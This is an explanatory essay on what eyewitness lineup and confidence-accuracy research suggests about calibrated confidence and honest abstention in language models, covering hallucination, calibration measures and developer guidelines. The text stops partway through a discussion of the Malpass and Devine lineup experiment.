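# What eyewitness confidence research teaches about honest abstention in language models

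## Police lineups, language models and the terms needed to compare them

Research on eyewitness identification examines how well people recognise someone they saw commit a crime, and whether witnesses who sound sure are more likely to be right. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar problem because they answer nearly everything people ask, and their wrong answers can read just like right ones. A model can reply that it does not know, just as a witness can decline to identify anyone. Psychologists have spent decades testing when witnesses use that option well and how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy, usually by showing volunteers a filmed crime whose culprit the experimenter knows. Designers of language models now want to know the same things about their systems.

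### How a lineup works

Police hold a lineup (in Britain, an identity parade) when they already have a suspect and want to know whether a witness recognises that person. They place the suspect among several fillers, people who fit the witness's description of the culprit but whom the police know to be innocent. American police often use six photographs, and many British forces show video clips. The witness can identify the suspect, pick a filler or pick no one.

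The suspect may or may not be the culprit, and which responses count as errors depends on that.

| Witness's response | Culprit present (the suspect is guilty) | Culprit absent (the suspect is innocent) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the suspect | Correct | Error: the witness accuses an innocent suspect |
| Picks a filler | Error: the witness misses the culprit and picks an innocent person | Error, but police know that the filler is innocent |
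| Picks no one | Error: the witness misses the culprit | Correct |

An experimenter knows which column applies, but a detective does not, so in a real case an identification of the suspect could belong in either. Fillers are useful because picking one is always an error. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who guesses blindly will pick the suspect one time in six and a filler, who is known to be innocent, the other five. This protection fails if the suspect stands out, for example as the only person with the tattoo the witness described, because then even a witness who is guessing will pick the suspect.

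Culprit-absent lineups pose a particular risk of mistaken identification. Psychologists have proposed that many witnesses use relative judgement, meaning that they compare the faces with one another and choose whoever looks most like the culprit. Someone will always look most like the culprit, even when the culprit is absent. Researchers therefore advise police to tell witnesses beforehand that the culprit may not be there and that they need not choose anyone, and studies have found that this instruction reduces mistaken identifications. They also advise that the officer running the lineup should not know which person is the suspect, so that the officer cannot give the witness hints.

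A witness who picks no one from a lineup may mean "he isn't there" or "I can't tell." The first is a judgement about the lineup, and it can be right or wrong. The second is an abstention, which means the witness declines to answer. If the police write down only "no identification," the record doesn't show which the witness meant.

Mistaken identifications have sent innocent people to prison. In one count of 349 people in the United States exonerated by DNA evidence, 258 (74%) had cases that involved a mistaken eyewitness. That figure is not a general error rate for witnesses, because DNA exonerations come disproportionately from rape cases, where the victim's identification is often the main evidence. Most of these witnesses were sincere, among them Jennifer Thompson, whose testimony helped convict Ronald Cotton of a rape he had not committed. Cross-examination works better against a liar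 than against a witness who believes a false account. When a case depends on identification, judges in England must warn juries that a mistaken witness can be convincing.

### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Training starts with passages of existing text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To produce an answer, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

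A model at this stage continues documents, which is not always the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, and human raters, other models or automatic checks score them. Training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. If "I don't know" earns no more credit than a wrong answer, a guess can score better than "I don't know" and never scores worse.

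A user might ask a language model for the birthday of a little-known chemist. The model's training text contained many birthdays, so it has learned well that the answer should be a day, a month and a year. If this chemist's birthday appeared once or never, the model's probabilities will spread over many dates. Sampling from them still produces a date, stated in the same grammar and assured tone as a correct answer, so the user cannot see how widely the probabilities were spread. Researchers call such output hallucination. Like a sincere witness's mistake, it can occur without any intent to deceive, so a rule against lying will not prevent it.

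Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its tokens (token-probability confidence), or they can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers (verbal confidence). Witnesses offer only verbal confidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, reported that neither kind reliably matched the model's accuracy and that verbal confidence tended to be too high.

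### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition tells models, as a rule of thumb, to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). The need to do so grows with the model's degree of doubt and with the harm a wrong answer could cause. The Model Spec also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer (one that comes with a statement of doubt), no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

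One of OpenAI's examples uses MD5 hashes, 32-character strings that a standard algorithm computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model that has memorised it should give it. Asked for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say that it is not sure and suggest running a dedicated tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's" breaks the guideline, and giving it without that hedge is worse. The guideline also penalises excessive caution. On a difficult competition mathematics problem, a model should neither confidently give a wrong solution nor reply that the question is too hard for it. By default, OpenAI wanted models to express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages, which makes their doubt easy to read but hard to check against a record of right and wrong answers.

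OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clearer guidance on questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the whole document around five values, a change it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

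In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude, the model it develops, to be very helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". This honesty includes being calibrated, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Anthropic's reason is that people will need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems grow more capable and influential.

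These documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. When OpenAI tested compliance with the Spec as a whole, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That overall score does not show how well the models handle uncertainty in particular.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

Models abstain for several reasons. Wen and colleagues describe a system that computes three scores: whether the question can be answered, how confident the model is in its answer, and whether the question and answer fit human values. The system abstains if any score falls below its cutoff. The comparison with witnesses mostly concerns the confidence score. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may know the answer, so its refusal doesn't indicate how confident it is. Honest abstention means abstaining when, and because, one's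 confidence in the answer is too low for the stakes.

The first score also has a counterpart in the lineup. A question with no correct answer resembles a culprit-absent lineup. A model that replies "that novel was never written" and a witness who says the culprit is not there have both made a judgement, and both may be quite sure.

Two measures describe how a model abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. For example, a model that would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all might abstain on 300 of them in either of two ways.

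| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | 100% | 60% |
| Abstain on 300 questions at random | 420 | 280 | 70% | 60% |
| Abstain on 250 would-be errors and 50 would-be right answers | 550 | 150 | 70% | 79% |

Random abstention removes 120 errors, and a developer who counted only errors might report an improvement. But it also removes 180 right answers, so an answer the user receives is still only 60% likely to be correct. The selective policy loses one right answer for every five errors it avoids. The best possible result with 300 abstentions would be 600 right and 100 wrong, or 86% accuracy. Both policies have the same coverage, but only the selective one shows self-knowledge, in the limited sense that the model's choice to abstain helps predict which of its answers would have been wrong.

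### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory explains what makes selective abstention possible and what limits it. It grew out of work on radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint mark on a screen is an aircraft or noise. The theory separates the quality of the evidence from the decision-maker's willingness to say yes.

For a witness, the evidence is how strongly a face matches the memory of the culprit. The culprit's face will on average produce a stronger match than an innocent person's, but the two ranges of match strength overlap because a witness may have had a poor view of the culprit and some innocent people look like the culprit. The witness makes an identification when the match exceeds a threshold, which psychologists call the response criterion. A language model can be described the same way if the evidence is its internal support for an answer. Right answers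 tend to have more support than wrong ones, but the ranges again overlap. The distance between the two ranges determines discrimination, which is how well confidence, or the choice to abstain, separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose the evidence for a model's right answers and for its wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for right answers centred 1.5 standard deviations higher. A threshold halfway between the centres lets through 77% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones. Of the 1,000 questions above, the model then answers 464 correctly and 91 wrongly, for a selective accuracy of 84% at a coverage of about 55%. Raising the threshold to the centre of the curve for right answers lets through half of the right answers (300) and 7% of the wrong ones (27). Selective accuracy rises to 92% and coverage falls to 33%. The model is more cautious,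 but it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because the curves have not moved. A rise in selective accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination unless coverage stays the same, as it does for the two abstaining policies in the table.

Lineup researchers have long argued over whether sequential lineups improve discrimination, the ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. In a sequential lineup the witness sees the faces one at a time and decides on each before seeing the next, while in a simultaneous lineup all the faces appear together. In 2011 Nancy Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Gary Wells pooled 72 tests from 23 laboratories, with 13,143 participants. Sequential lineups reduced identifications of guilty suspects by 8 percentage points and mistaken identifications by about 22 points. Suspects identified in sequential lineups were also more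 likely to be guilty. Scott Gronlund and colleagues have replied that the sequential format only makes witnesses more reluctant to choose. The higher likelihood of guilt cannot settle the argument, since a higher threshold for choosing would produce it without any gain in discrimination.

The right threshold depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, and more than 90% sure if the penalty is nine. OpenAI's 2025 ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't specify how much better one is than another, so it does not fix a threshold.

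### Calibration

A rule such as "answer above 90%" works as intended only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches actual accuracy. Of the answers to which a model attaches 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Either calibration or discrimination can be perfect while the other is poor. If the model in the example attached 60% confidence to each of its 1,000 answers, 600 of which are right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Another model might attach 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. A threshold of 97% would then remove every error, but a user who took the 95% at face value would be misled every time.

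Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, which Wen and colleagues list among the standard measures. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate the two at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. For the two bell curves above, AUROC is about 0.86.

Calibration is easier to measure in models than in people. A developer can ask one model thousands of questions and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. A witness to a real crime usually makes only one identification, so psychologists pool many witnesses and calculate how often those who said they were 90% sure were right. A court that relies on such figures is judging one witness by the accuracy of a group.

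### Four views of the comparison

Research findings support at least four views of what eyewitnesses can teach the designers of language models. The first, associated with the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells, is that a witness's confidence statement is a good guide to accuracy if it is recorded at the first test of memory and under fair conditions, and that a model's confidence deserves similar trust if developers collect it with similar care. The second emphasizes the response format, holding that people and models guess when pushed to answer and so need an explicit option not to. The third is that confidence changes with what others say after the answer, and that a witness praised by a police officer is somewhat like a model rewarded in training for its raters' approval. The fourth is that a language model is too unlike a person remembering an event for any of these lessons to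 apply without new evidence from models.

Researchers disagree on four questions that experiments can address. The first is whether high confidence still means high accuracy when a witness's memory is poor or a model's knowledge is limited. The second is whether an option to abstain removes errors selectively or only lowers coverage, as random abstention does in the table. The third is whether developers can reward abstention in training and still get truthful statements of confidence. The fourth is whether jurors and users interpret confidence correctly, because even well-calibrated confidence does little good if they misread it.

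## The view that a first statement of confidence can be trusted

American courts grew more suspicious of confident witnesses in the early twenty-first century. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that a witness's certainty could help them judge an identification. Utah's held in 2012 that such an instruction was an error, and in the same year Connecticut's wrote that courts nationwide accepted "at best a weak correlation" between confidence and accuracy. The judges were following the psychologists. In a 2014 court brief the American Psychological Association quoted average correlations between little more than 0 and .29, along with an older analysis that gave .41 for certain kinds of identification. (A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.)

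In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) argued that the courts had drawn the wrong conclusion from sound data. They claimed that if police test a witness's memory properly and record confidence at once, a high-confidence identification of the suspect is very likely to be right. They also claimed that a low-confidence identification is risky even when the police run the lineup well. Wells was an unlikely defender of confident witnesses, since he ran some of the best-known experiments on how police comments inflate confidence.

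### How accurate witnesses can produce a low correlation

The near-zero correlations between confidence and accuracy go back to studies from the 1970s that pooled all witnesses, including those who picked no one. In 1995 Siegfried Sporer and colleagues looked separately at choosers, the witnesses who had picked either the suspect or a filler. Their average correlation was .41, a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions, but later authors often cited the 1995 review as evidence that the relationship was weak.

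Even a correlation of .41 understates how much a court can learn from a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells invented data for 30 choosers to show why. The correlation between confidence and accuracy in these data is only .36.

| Confidence (5 is highest) | Correct, among all choosers | Correct, among those who picked the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 4 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
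| 3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 2 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 1 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Accuracy rises with each step in confidence, from a third to four fifths among all choosers. The correlation stays low because it measures how closely individual witnesses fit a straight line, and each witness scores either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), even where average accuracy is 0.8. That measure doesn't help a juror, who wants to know how often witnesses as sure as this one are right. The table shows that rate.

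In 1996 Peter Juslin, Nils Olsson and Anders Winman pointed out a more basic problem, that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. In that case, the correlation equals the standard deviation of their confidence divided by the standard deviation of their accuracy. Suppose half of a group say they are 60% sure, the other half say 80%, and both halves are right exactly that often. The standard deviation is 10 percentage points for confidence and about 46 for accuracy, so the correlation is .22. In a second group, also perfectly calibrated, half say 10% and half say 90%, and the correlation is .80. It is higher only because the second group's memories varied more in quality.

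### Counting only the errors that could convict someone

Juslin and his colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against each level of confidence in a calibration curve. Neil Brewer and Wells published an influential example in 2006, in which witnesses to a filmed crime had to recognise a thief and a waiter. Among witnesses who picked someone, those who were 0–20% confident were right 26.6% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 84.9% of the time. The correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same experiment were .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter.

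On that curve, the most confident witnesses still look overconfident, since they reported at least 90% confidence and were right 85% of the time. But a calibration curve counts every filler pick as an error, even though nobody prosecutes a filler and a witness who picked one will not testify against the defendant. In 2015, Laura Mickes proposed the confidence-accuracy characteristic curve, which leaves out filler picks. It shows the share of identified suspects who were guilty at each level of confidence.

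Many experiments did not designate an innocent suspect in their culprit-absent lineups. For those, Wixted and Wells estimated how many witnesses would have picked an innocent suspect by dividing the number of people picked from culprit-absent lineups by the lineup size. They reasoned that an innocent suspect in a fair lineup attracts no more than an equal share of the picks. In one of their worked examples, witnesses viewing eight-person lineups make 80 correct high-confidence identifications and 80 wrong high-confidence picks from culprit-absent lineups, so the calibration score is 50%. Only about 10 of the 80 wrong picks would have been of an innocent suspect, so the accuracy of suspect identifications is 80 out of 90, or 89%. The second figure is higher because it excludes the other 70 errors, which were picks of fillers, and not because the witnesses' memories were any better.

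The American Psychological Association's brief described research in which as many as 40% of choosers were wrong despite saying they were 90–100% sure. By the same arithmetic, if all those errors had come from fair six-person lineups without the culprit, a sixth of them would have fallen on the suspect, and only 10% of suspect identifications would have been wrong.

### What the reanalysis found

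Wixted and Wells asked Sporer and his co-authors for the original data from 30 experiments in the 1995 review, but data from only three were still available. The average correlation in those three was .37, close to that of the full set, so they were a reasonable sample of the research that had persuaded the courts. When Wixted and Wells plotted the data the new way, suspect identifications were 61.4% accurate at the lowest level of confidence and 97.0% accurate at the highest.

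They then replotted 20 later studies in which adults viewed lineups designed to be fair and rated their confidence within five minutes. In the 15 studies that used a scale from 0 to 100, identifications made with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 37.5% to 83.3% across studies. Identifications made with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time, ranging only from 94.2% to 99.7%. Even the low-confidence identifications were more accurate on average than random picks, which would have been right 50% of the time because about half the lineups contained the culprit.

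Many of these percentages are estimates. For studies without published raw data, Wixted and Wells read the points off printed graphs and converted them with the division described above, which assumes that the innocent suspect looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did. That assumption could fail by chance in any one study, so they rest their case on the whole set. At least one result fits their view less well. When Melissa Colloff and colleagues tested fair lineups in 2016, high-confidence identifications were only about 86% accurate, and Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason for the difference.

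Real police lineups are harder to score because nobody knows who is guilty, but an estimate is possible because fillers are known to be innocent. In a 2013 study in Houston, officers who did not know which person was the suspect ran 348 six-person photo lineups for robbery cases. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There were five fillers for every suspect, so 17 filler picks imply about three picks of an innocent suspect. About 69 of the 72 suspect picks were therefore correct, or 96%. In an earlier study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, witnesses made 26 rapid, completely certain identifications from lineups in which the suspect was a stranger to them, and 25 were of the suspect.

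Of the 89 Houston witnesses who were highly confident in their pick, about 69 were right, or 78%. The 96% figure excludes picks of fillers, who are known to be innocent, and those picks made up most of the mistakes. A prosecutor needs the 96% figure, but the 78% is a closer measure of how reliable the witnesses' confidence was.

High-confidence accuracy also depends on how often police put the culprit in the lineup. Using data from one experiment with fair lineups, Wixted and Wells calculated that high-confidence identifications stay above 90% accurate until fewer than 35% of lineups contain the culprit. At 35%, low-confidence identifications are only 63% accurate. A statistical model estimated that about 35% of the Houston lineups contained the culprit, which is close to the point where high-confidence accuracy drops below 90%. The share may be lower for some other police forces, because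 in 40% of the cases in one set of Northern California files, there was no evidence against the suspect before the lineup.

Guilty pleas can also change the proportion of innocent people among the defendants who go to trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 high-confidence identifications, of which 2% are mistaken. If all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, the courts will try 200 innocent people and 294 guilty ones. Two in five defendants at trial would then be innocent, although the witnesses were 98% accurate at the lineup. Under another set of assumptions, accuracy at trial was still 96%. An error rate measured at the lineup therefore does not automatically apply to the cases that reach a later stage.

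### The Cotton case and the pristine conditions

Jennifer Thompson hesitated over a set of police photographs for nearly five minutes before she picked out Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy." The police then made comments that supported her choice, and she became steadily surer. They also held a live lineup that included Cotton. Bobby Poole, the man who had raped her, was in neither the photographs nor the lineup. At the trial in 1985 she identified Cotton with confidence, and the jury convicted him largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been completely confident when she looked at the photographs.

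Wixted and Wells think Thompson's first statement was accurate and the legal system was wrong to ignore it. They cite the law professor Brandon Garrett, who studied DNA exonerations that involved a mistaken witness. In every case, the witness was highly confident in court, but in most, the first identification had been hesitant. These cases show how much information a court loses when it hears only the later statement, though they cannot show how often hesitant witnesses are right, because they include only wrongful convictions.

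Thompson's photo lineup also contained only suspects, which broke one of the five rules that Wixted and Wells call pristine conditions. A lineup should have one suspect, and everyone else should be a filler. Without fillers, a witness who is guessing always picks a suspect, so the lineup gives police no way to catch a wrong guess.

The suspect should not stand out, either. Colloff and colleagues showed participants a film of a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, high-confidence identifications were about 66% accurate, 20 points lower than in fair lineups. Police can create this problem without noticing. They found Michael McAlister through a sketch based on a victim's description, so he resembled the man she remembered. He spent 29 years in prison for a crime he had not committed. When police find a suspect through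 a sketch, the fillers need to resemble the sketch as well.

Another rule is to warn witnesses that the culprit may be absent, which counters the common belief that their job is to find him and that picking no one is a failure. In 2012 Deah Quinlivan and colleagues found that this warning lost most of its effect if witnesses had earlier heard suggestions that the culprit would be there. An officer who phones a witness to say "we got the guy" may therefore weaken the warning before giving it.

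Keeping the suspect's identity from the officer guards against even unintended hints through tone or gesture. The officer should also ask immediately how confident the witness is, because later confidence reflects whatever the witness has heard since, including praise for choosing the suspect. Confidence also grows as the witness sees the suspect again, in another lineup or at a hearing, because the face becomes more familiar and the witness can mistake that familiarity for a better memory of the crime.

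In *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) caution against misreading these rules. Wixted and Wells had shown that confidence is highly informative if conditions are pristine, not that it is informative *only if* they are. In the unfair lineups that Wixted and Wells reviewed, more confident witnesses were still more accurate than less confident ones, although the most confident were wrong more often than in fair lineups. Some of the other rules seem to matter less to whether confidence is informative. In one experiment by Mickes and her co-workers, suspect identifications were 93% accurate whether or not witnesses were warned that the culprit might be absent. In another, by Steven Clark and colleagues, officers who knew which person was the suspect steered witnesses towards him. Witnesses steered to an innocent suspect reported lower confidence, so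 their doubt was still informative.

Mickes and colleagues worried that judges might tell jurors to disregard confidence after any departure from the rules, and that jurors would then focus on the procedure and ignore confidence, which is better evidence. They added that the rules change. In 2011 many researchers would have included sequential presentation in the rules, but by 2017 the US Department of Justice was suggesting that it might make identifications less accurate. In another commentary, Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan credited Wixted and Wells with important new findings and significant reanalyses, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*.

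The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Mickes and her co-authors are mostly defending the claim that more confident witnesses are more likely to be right, which can hold even when a lineup is biased. But the bias lowers how accurate witnesses are at a given level of confidence. Witnesses who say "I'm certain" might be right 97% of the time after one lineup and 66% after another, and a jury that does not know how biased the lineup was cannot correct for it.

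### Why confidence says less when a witness picks no one

Everything so far concerns witnesses who picked somebody. Confidence is a much poorer guide for those who reject the lineup, and researchers who mix the two groups can miss the relationship between confidence and accuracy altogether. Dutch police guidelines from 2013 told officers not to ask witnesses how confident they were, because "The answer is of no use." Three Dutch experiments seemed to support this advice, but Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* that none of them had analysed the two groups separately.

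Sauerland and her co-authors showed 293 people a film of a wallet theft and, ten minutes later, an eight-person lineup that followed Dutch police rules. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was .41 for the 71 people who picked someone and .19 for the 222 who rejected the lineup. Choosers' confidence was close to their accuracy. Rejecters were overconfident, especially those who said they were 90–100% sure, and 84 of them had rejected a lineup that included the thief.

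When the researchers reanalysed two of the older Dutch experiments, splitting the groups produced a strong relationship only among choosers aged 40 or younger. The correlations were .36 and .37, in groups of only 21 and 17 people. A separate experiment with 2,670 participants found no such effect of age in fair lineups, so the age pattern may well be an accident of small samples.

Signal detection theory offers a likely explanation for the gap between choosers and rejecters. A very strong match between a face and the witness's memory is good evidence because faces other than the culprit's rarely produce one. Wixted and Wells use an illustration in which 37% of culprits' faces, but only 2% of innocent people's, match the memory strongly enough for a high-confidence identification. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent people, 95% of those identifications are correct. Weaker matches, which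 lead to low-confidence identifications, come from 13% of culprits and 9% of innocent people, so only 59% of those identifications are correct.

A very weak match is less informative than a very strong one, because it can come from either an innocent stranger or a culprit the witness barely saw. Wixted and Wells draw a wider range of match strengths for culprits than for innocent people, so some culprits match very weakly. If both ranges are bell curves, Wixted and Wells's percentages imply that a witness who rules out a face is at most about 80% likely to be right, however weak the match. Rejecting a real lineup is harder still, because the witness has to rule out every face. The Dutch instructions also told witnesses to pick no one if they were in doubt, so the same confidence rating covers both witnesses who abstained and those who judged the culprit absent.

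In the fair-lineup data that Wixted and Wells examined, a confident rejection was stronger evidence of the suspect's innocence than a hesitant one, and they recommend that police also ask witnesses who reject a lineup how confident they are. But officers and researchers shouldn't read "90% sure" the same way for these witnesses as for those who identify someone.

The same reasoning suggests caution about a language model that answers "none of these" or "there is no such thing". If someone asks about an obscure novel, the model may have little internal support for the title because nobody ever wrote the book, or because the training text hardly mentioned it, and it can be hard for the model to distinguish the two cases. Its confidence in a denial may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy, even if its confidence in positive answers is a good one. There should be exceptions where a model's knowledge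 rules something out. For example, a model that has learned the names of the three Apollo 11 astronauts has positive grounds for denying that there was a fourth. A developer can check whether confidence in denials is reliable by scoring them separately from other answers, as lineup researchers eventually did with rejecters and choosers.

### Recording a model's first statement of confidence

Applied to models, this view implies that a model should give its confidence along with its answer, and that the system should save the two and keep them together. Suppose one program asks a model when regulators approved a drug, and the model replies "1987, about 60% sure". If a second program then writes a report that gives only the year, the reader, like Cotton's jury, sees a firm statement with no sign of the original doubt. Asking the model again after a user has agreed or argued with it is no substitute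 for keeping the first rating.

Confidence-accuracy characteristic curves work with any scale that runs from less sure to more sure, so the rating need not be a percentage. The Houston police used three categories, and the police in Hennepin County wrote down the witnesses' own words. Phrases such as "I think", which OpenAI prefers, can therefore also be checked for accuracy, as long as someone records how often answers with each phrase are right.

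Each pristine condition has a plausible counterpart in the way people question a model.

| Condition for a lineup | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| One suspect, with fillers known to be innocent | Tests that include options the developer knows to be false, so that a guess can show up as an error |
| The suspect does not stand out | Wording that does not hint at an answer, as "It was Edison, wasn't it?" does |
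| A warning that the culprit may be absent | A reminder that the question may have no correct answer |
| An officer who does not know who the suspect is | A fixed script for asking, written by someone who does not know which answer the user hopes for |
| Confidence recorded at once | A rating in the same reply as the first answer, saved before anyone reacts to it |

These pairings are an analogy, and each would need its own test. The lineup evidence suggests starting with the wording of the question, since high-confidence accuracy suffers most clearly when a suspect stands out. The warning may affect how often a witness or a model answers more than it affects their confidence.

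Fillers are the hardest part of the lineup to reproduce for a language model. Police can recognise a filler pick as an error, but nothing tells a user that a date from a model is wrong. The 97% accuracy that Wixted and Wells report excludes known errors, so it is the wrong figure to expect from a model in ordinary use. A fairer comparison is accuracy among all choosers at high confidence, which was about 85% for Brewer and Wells and 78% in Houston. Automatic checks can expose some errors, as fillers do. If a model invents a court case, a search of the legal database will reveal the error, and the developer can discard the answer before a user relies on it. The search would miss a wrong but plausible number in a real case, just as a lineup does not reveal the misidentification of an innocent suspect.

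Developers also need to watch for the problems of base rates and guilty pleas. A model that is right nine times out of ten on a broad test when it states 90% confidence may be right less often for users who ask mostly about obscure subjects. It may do worse still on the answers people dispute, which are not typical of all its answers, just as defendants who go to trial are not typical of all suspects.

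Researchers can measure directly how well a model's first statement of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In early work in 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used the probabilities that models assigned to their answers to study whether models can judge their own knowledge. Many researchers have since turned to verbal confidence, partly because some companies withhold those probabilities from outsiders. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task, from coding and mathematics to translation and moral judgement. Each model answered and then rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, including how much effort the task had taken and how able it was to do it.

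On a subset of the tasks, GPT 5.2 mini's confidence separated right from wrong answers well. AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one, was 0.88 when the researchers had the model work in steps and rate each step, and 0.89 when they asked for its four best guesses with a confidence for each. For comparison, the correlation of .41 for witnesses who pick someone corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.74, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong choosers whose confidence follows bell curves of equal width.

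That comparison favors the model, because the witnesses in a lineup experiment all saw the same crime, whereas the model faced a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The model could score well if its ratings only reflected which kinds of question it tends to get right, and didn't separate good answers from bad ones within each kind. Bhattacharyya and colleagues raise this possibility, but they found that the ratings of effort and ability kept most of their predictive value after they adjusted for an outside estimate of each task's difficulty, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

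The models' confidence was also too high in absolute terms. On the harder tasks it stayed well above their accuracy even in the largest models, so a user could not take "9 out of 10" literally. In most of the 12 models, ratings of effort or ability predicted errors better than confidence did. Choosing the best of the seven ratings for each model raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Effort was most useful for problems that required reasoning. Confidence and ability did better on questions that mainly required recalling a fact, which are the closest to a witness's task. A developer who follows Wixted and Wells in recording a model's first self-assessment therefore has reason to record other ratings as well as confidence.

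## The view that witnesses and models need an explicit option not to answer

Wixted and Wells want police to record a witness's confidence immediately after the identification, but by then the witness has already chosen someone, possibly by guessing. The second view is about the earlier step of asking the question. "Which of these men did you see?" presupposes that the witness saw one of them, and people usually assume that questioners expect an answer, so a helpful witness with a poor memory will guess. If so, many wrong answers come from how people ask and score questions, and the remedy is to tell witnesses and models explicitly that they may decline to answer.

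### Questions that nobody could answer

Children show the effect most clearly. In 1980 Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions with no sensible answer, such as "Is milk bigger than water?" and "Is red heavier than yellow?" Almost all the children answered, and some gave reasons. They seem to have assumed that an adult would not ask a meaningless question, and so looked for a meaning that would let them answer.

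The form of the question also affects whether people guess. Amanda Waterman, Mark Blades and Christopher Spencer asked children and adults about details of an event that they had no way of knowing. Most people said they did not know when the question asked for a specific detail, such as a name, but many more guessed when it asked for a yes or a no. A yes-or-no question makes guessing easy because it supplies the possible answers. A lineup does the same, since the witness only has to point at a face.

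An interviewer can be unsure what a witness means by "I don't know". A witness who gives that answer when a detective asks what colour the getaway car was may have forgotten the colour or may not remember any car. In 2013 Alan Scoboria and Stephanie Fisico reported that interviews improved when the interviewer encouraged "don't know" answers and then asked what the person meant by them.

### The warning that the culprit may be absent

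Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine published the best-known lineup experiment on this problem in 1981. They staged an act of vandalism during a lecture. A man they had hired entered the hall and, according to Florida Tech's *Eyewitness Errors*, exchanged heated words with the instructor. On one of the next three evenings, each of 100 witnesses viewed a live lineup with or without the vandal. Some witnesses received instructions implying that they should choose someone, while the others were given the option of choosing no one.

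When the vandal was absent from the lineup, 78% of the witnesses without an explicit option to pick no one chose an innocent man, compared with 33% of those who had it. When he was present, the option did not reduce correct identifications. Every mistaken witness who had the option picked no one, while those without it all picked the wrong man.

The gap between 78% and 33% probably overstates what a warning achieves in a police station. The experiment compared an invitation to decline with pressure to choose, and many real instructions fall in between. Its witnesses also had little reason to worry about the man they picked. Kohnken and Maass (1988), in *Eyewitness Testimony*, had 76 students watch a theft and later view a culprit-absent lineup, and told half of them beforehand that it was all a study. Pressure to choose produced more mistaken picks only among the students who knew this. A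 witness who believes a real person may go to prison has a reason to be cautious even without a warning.

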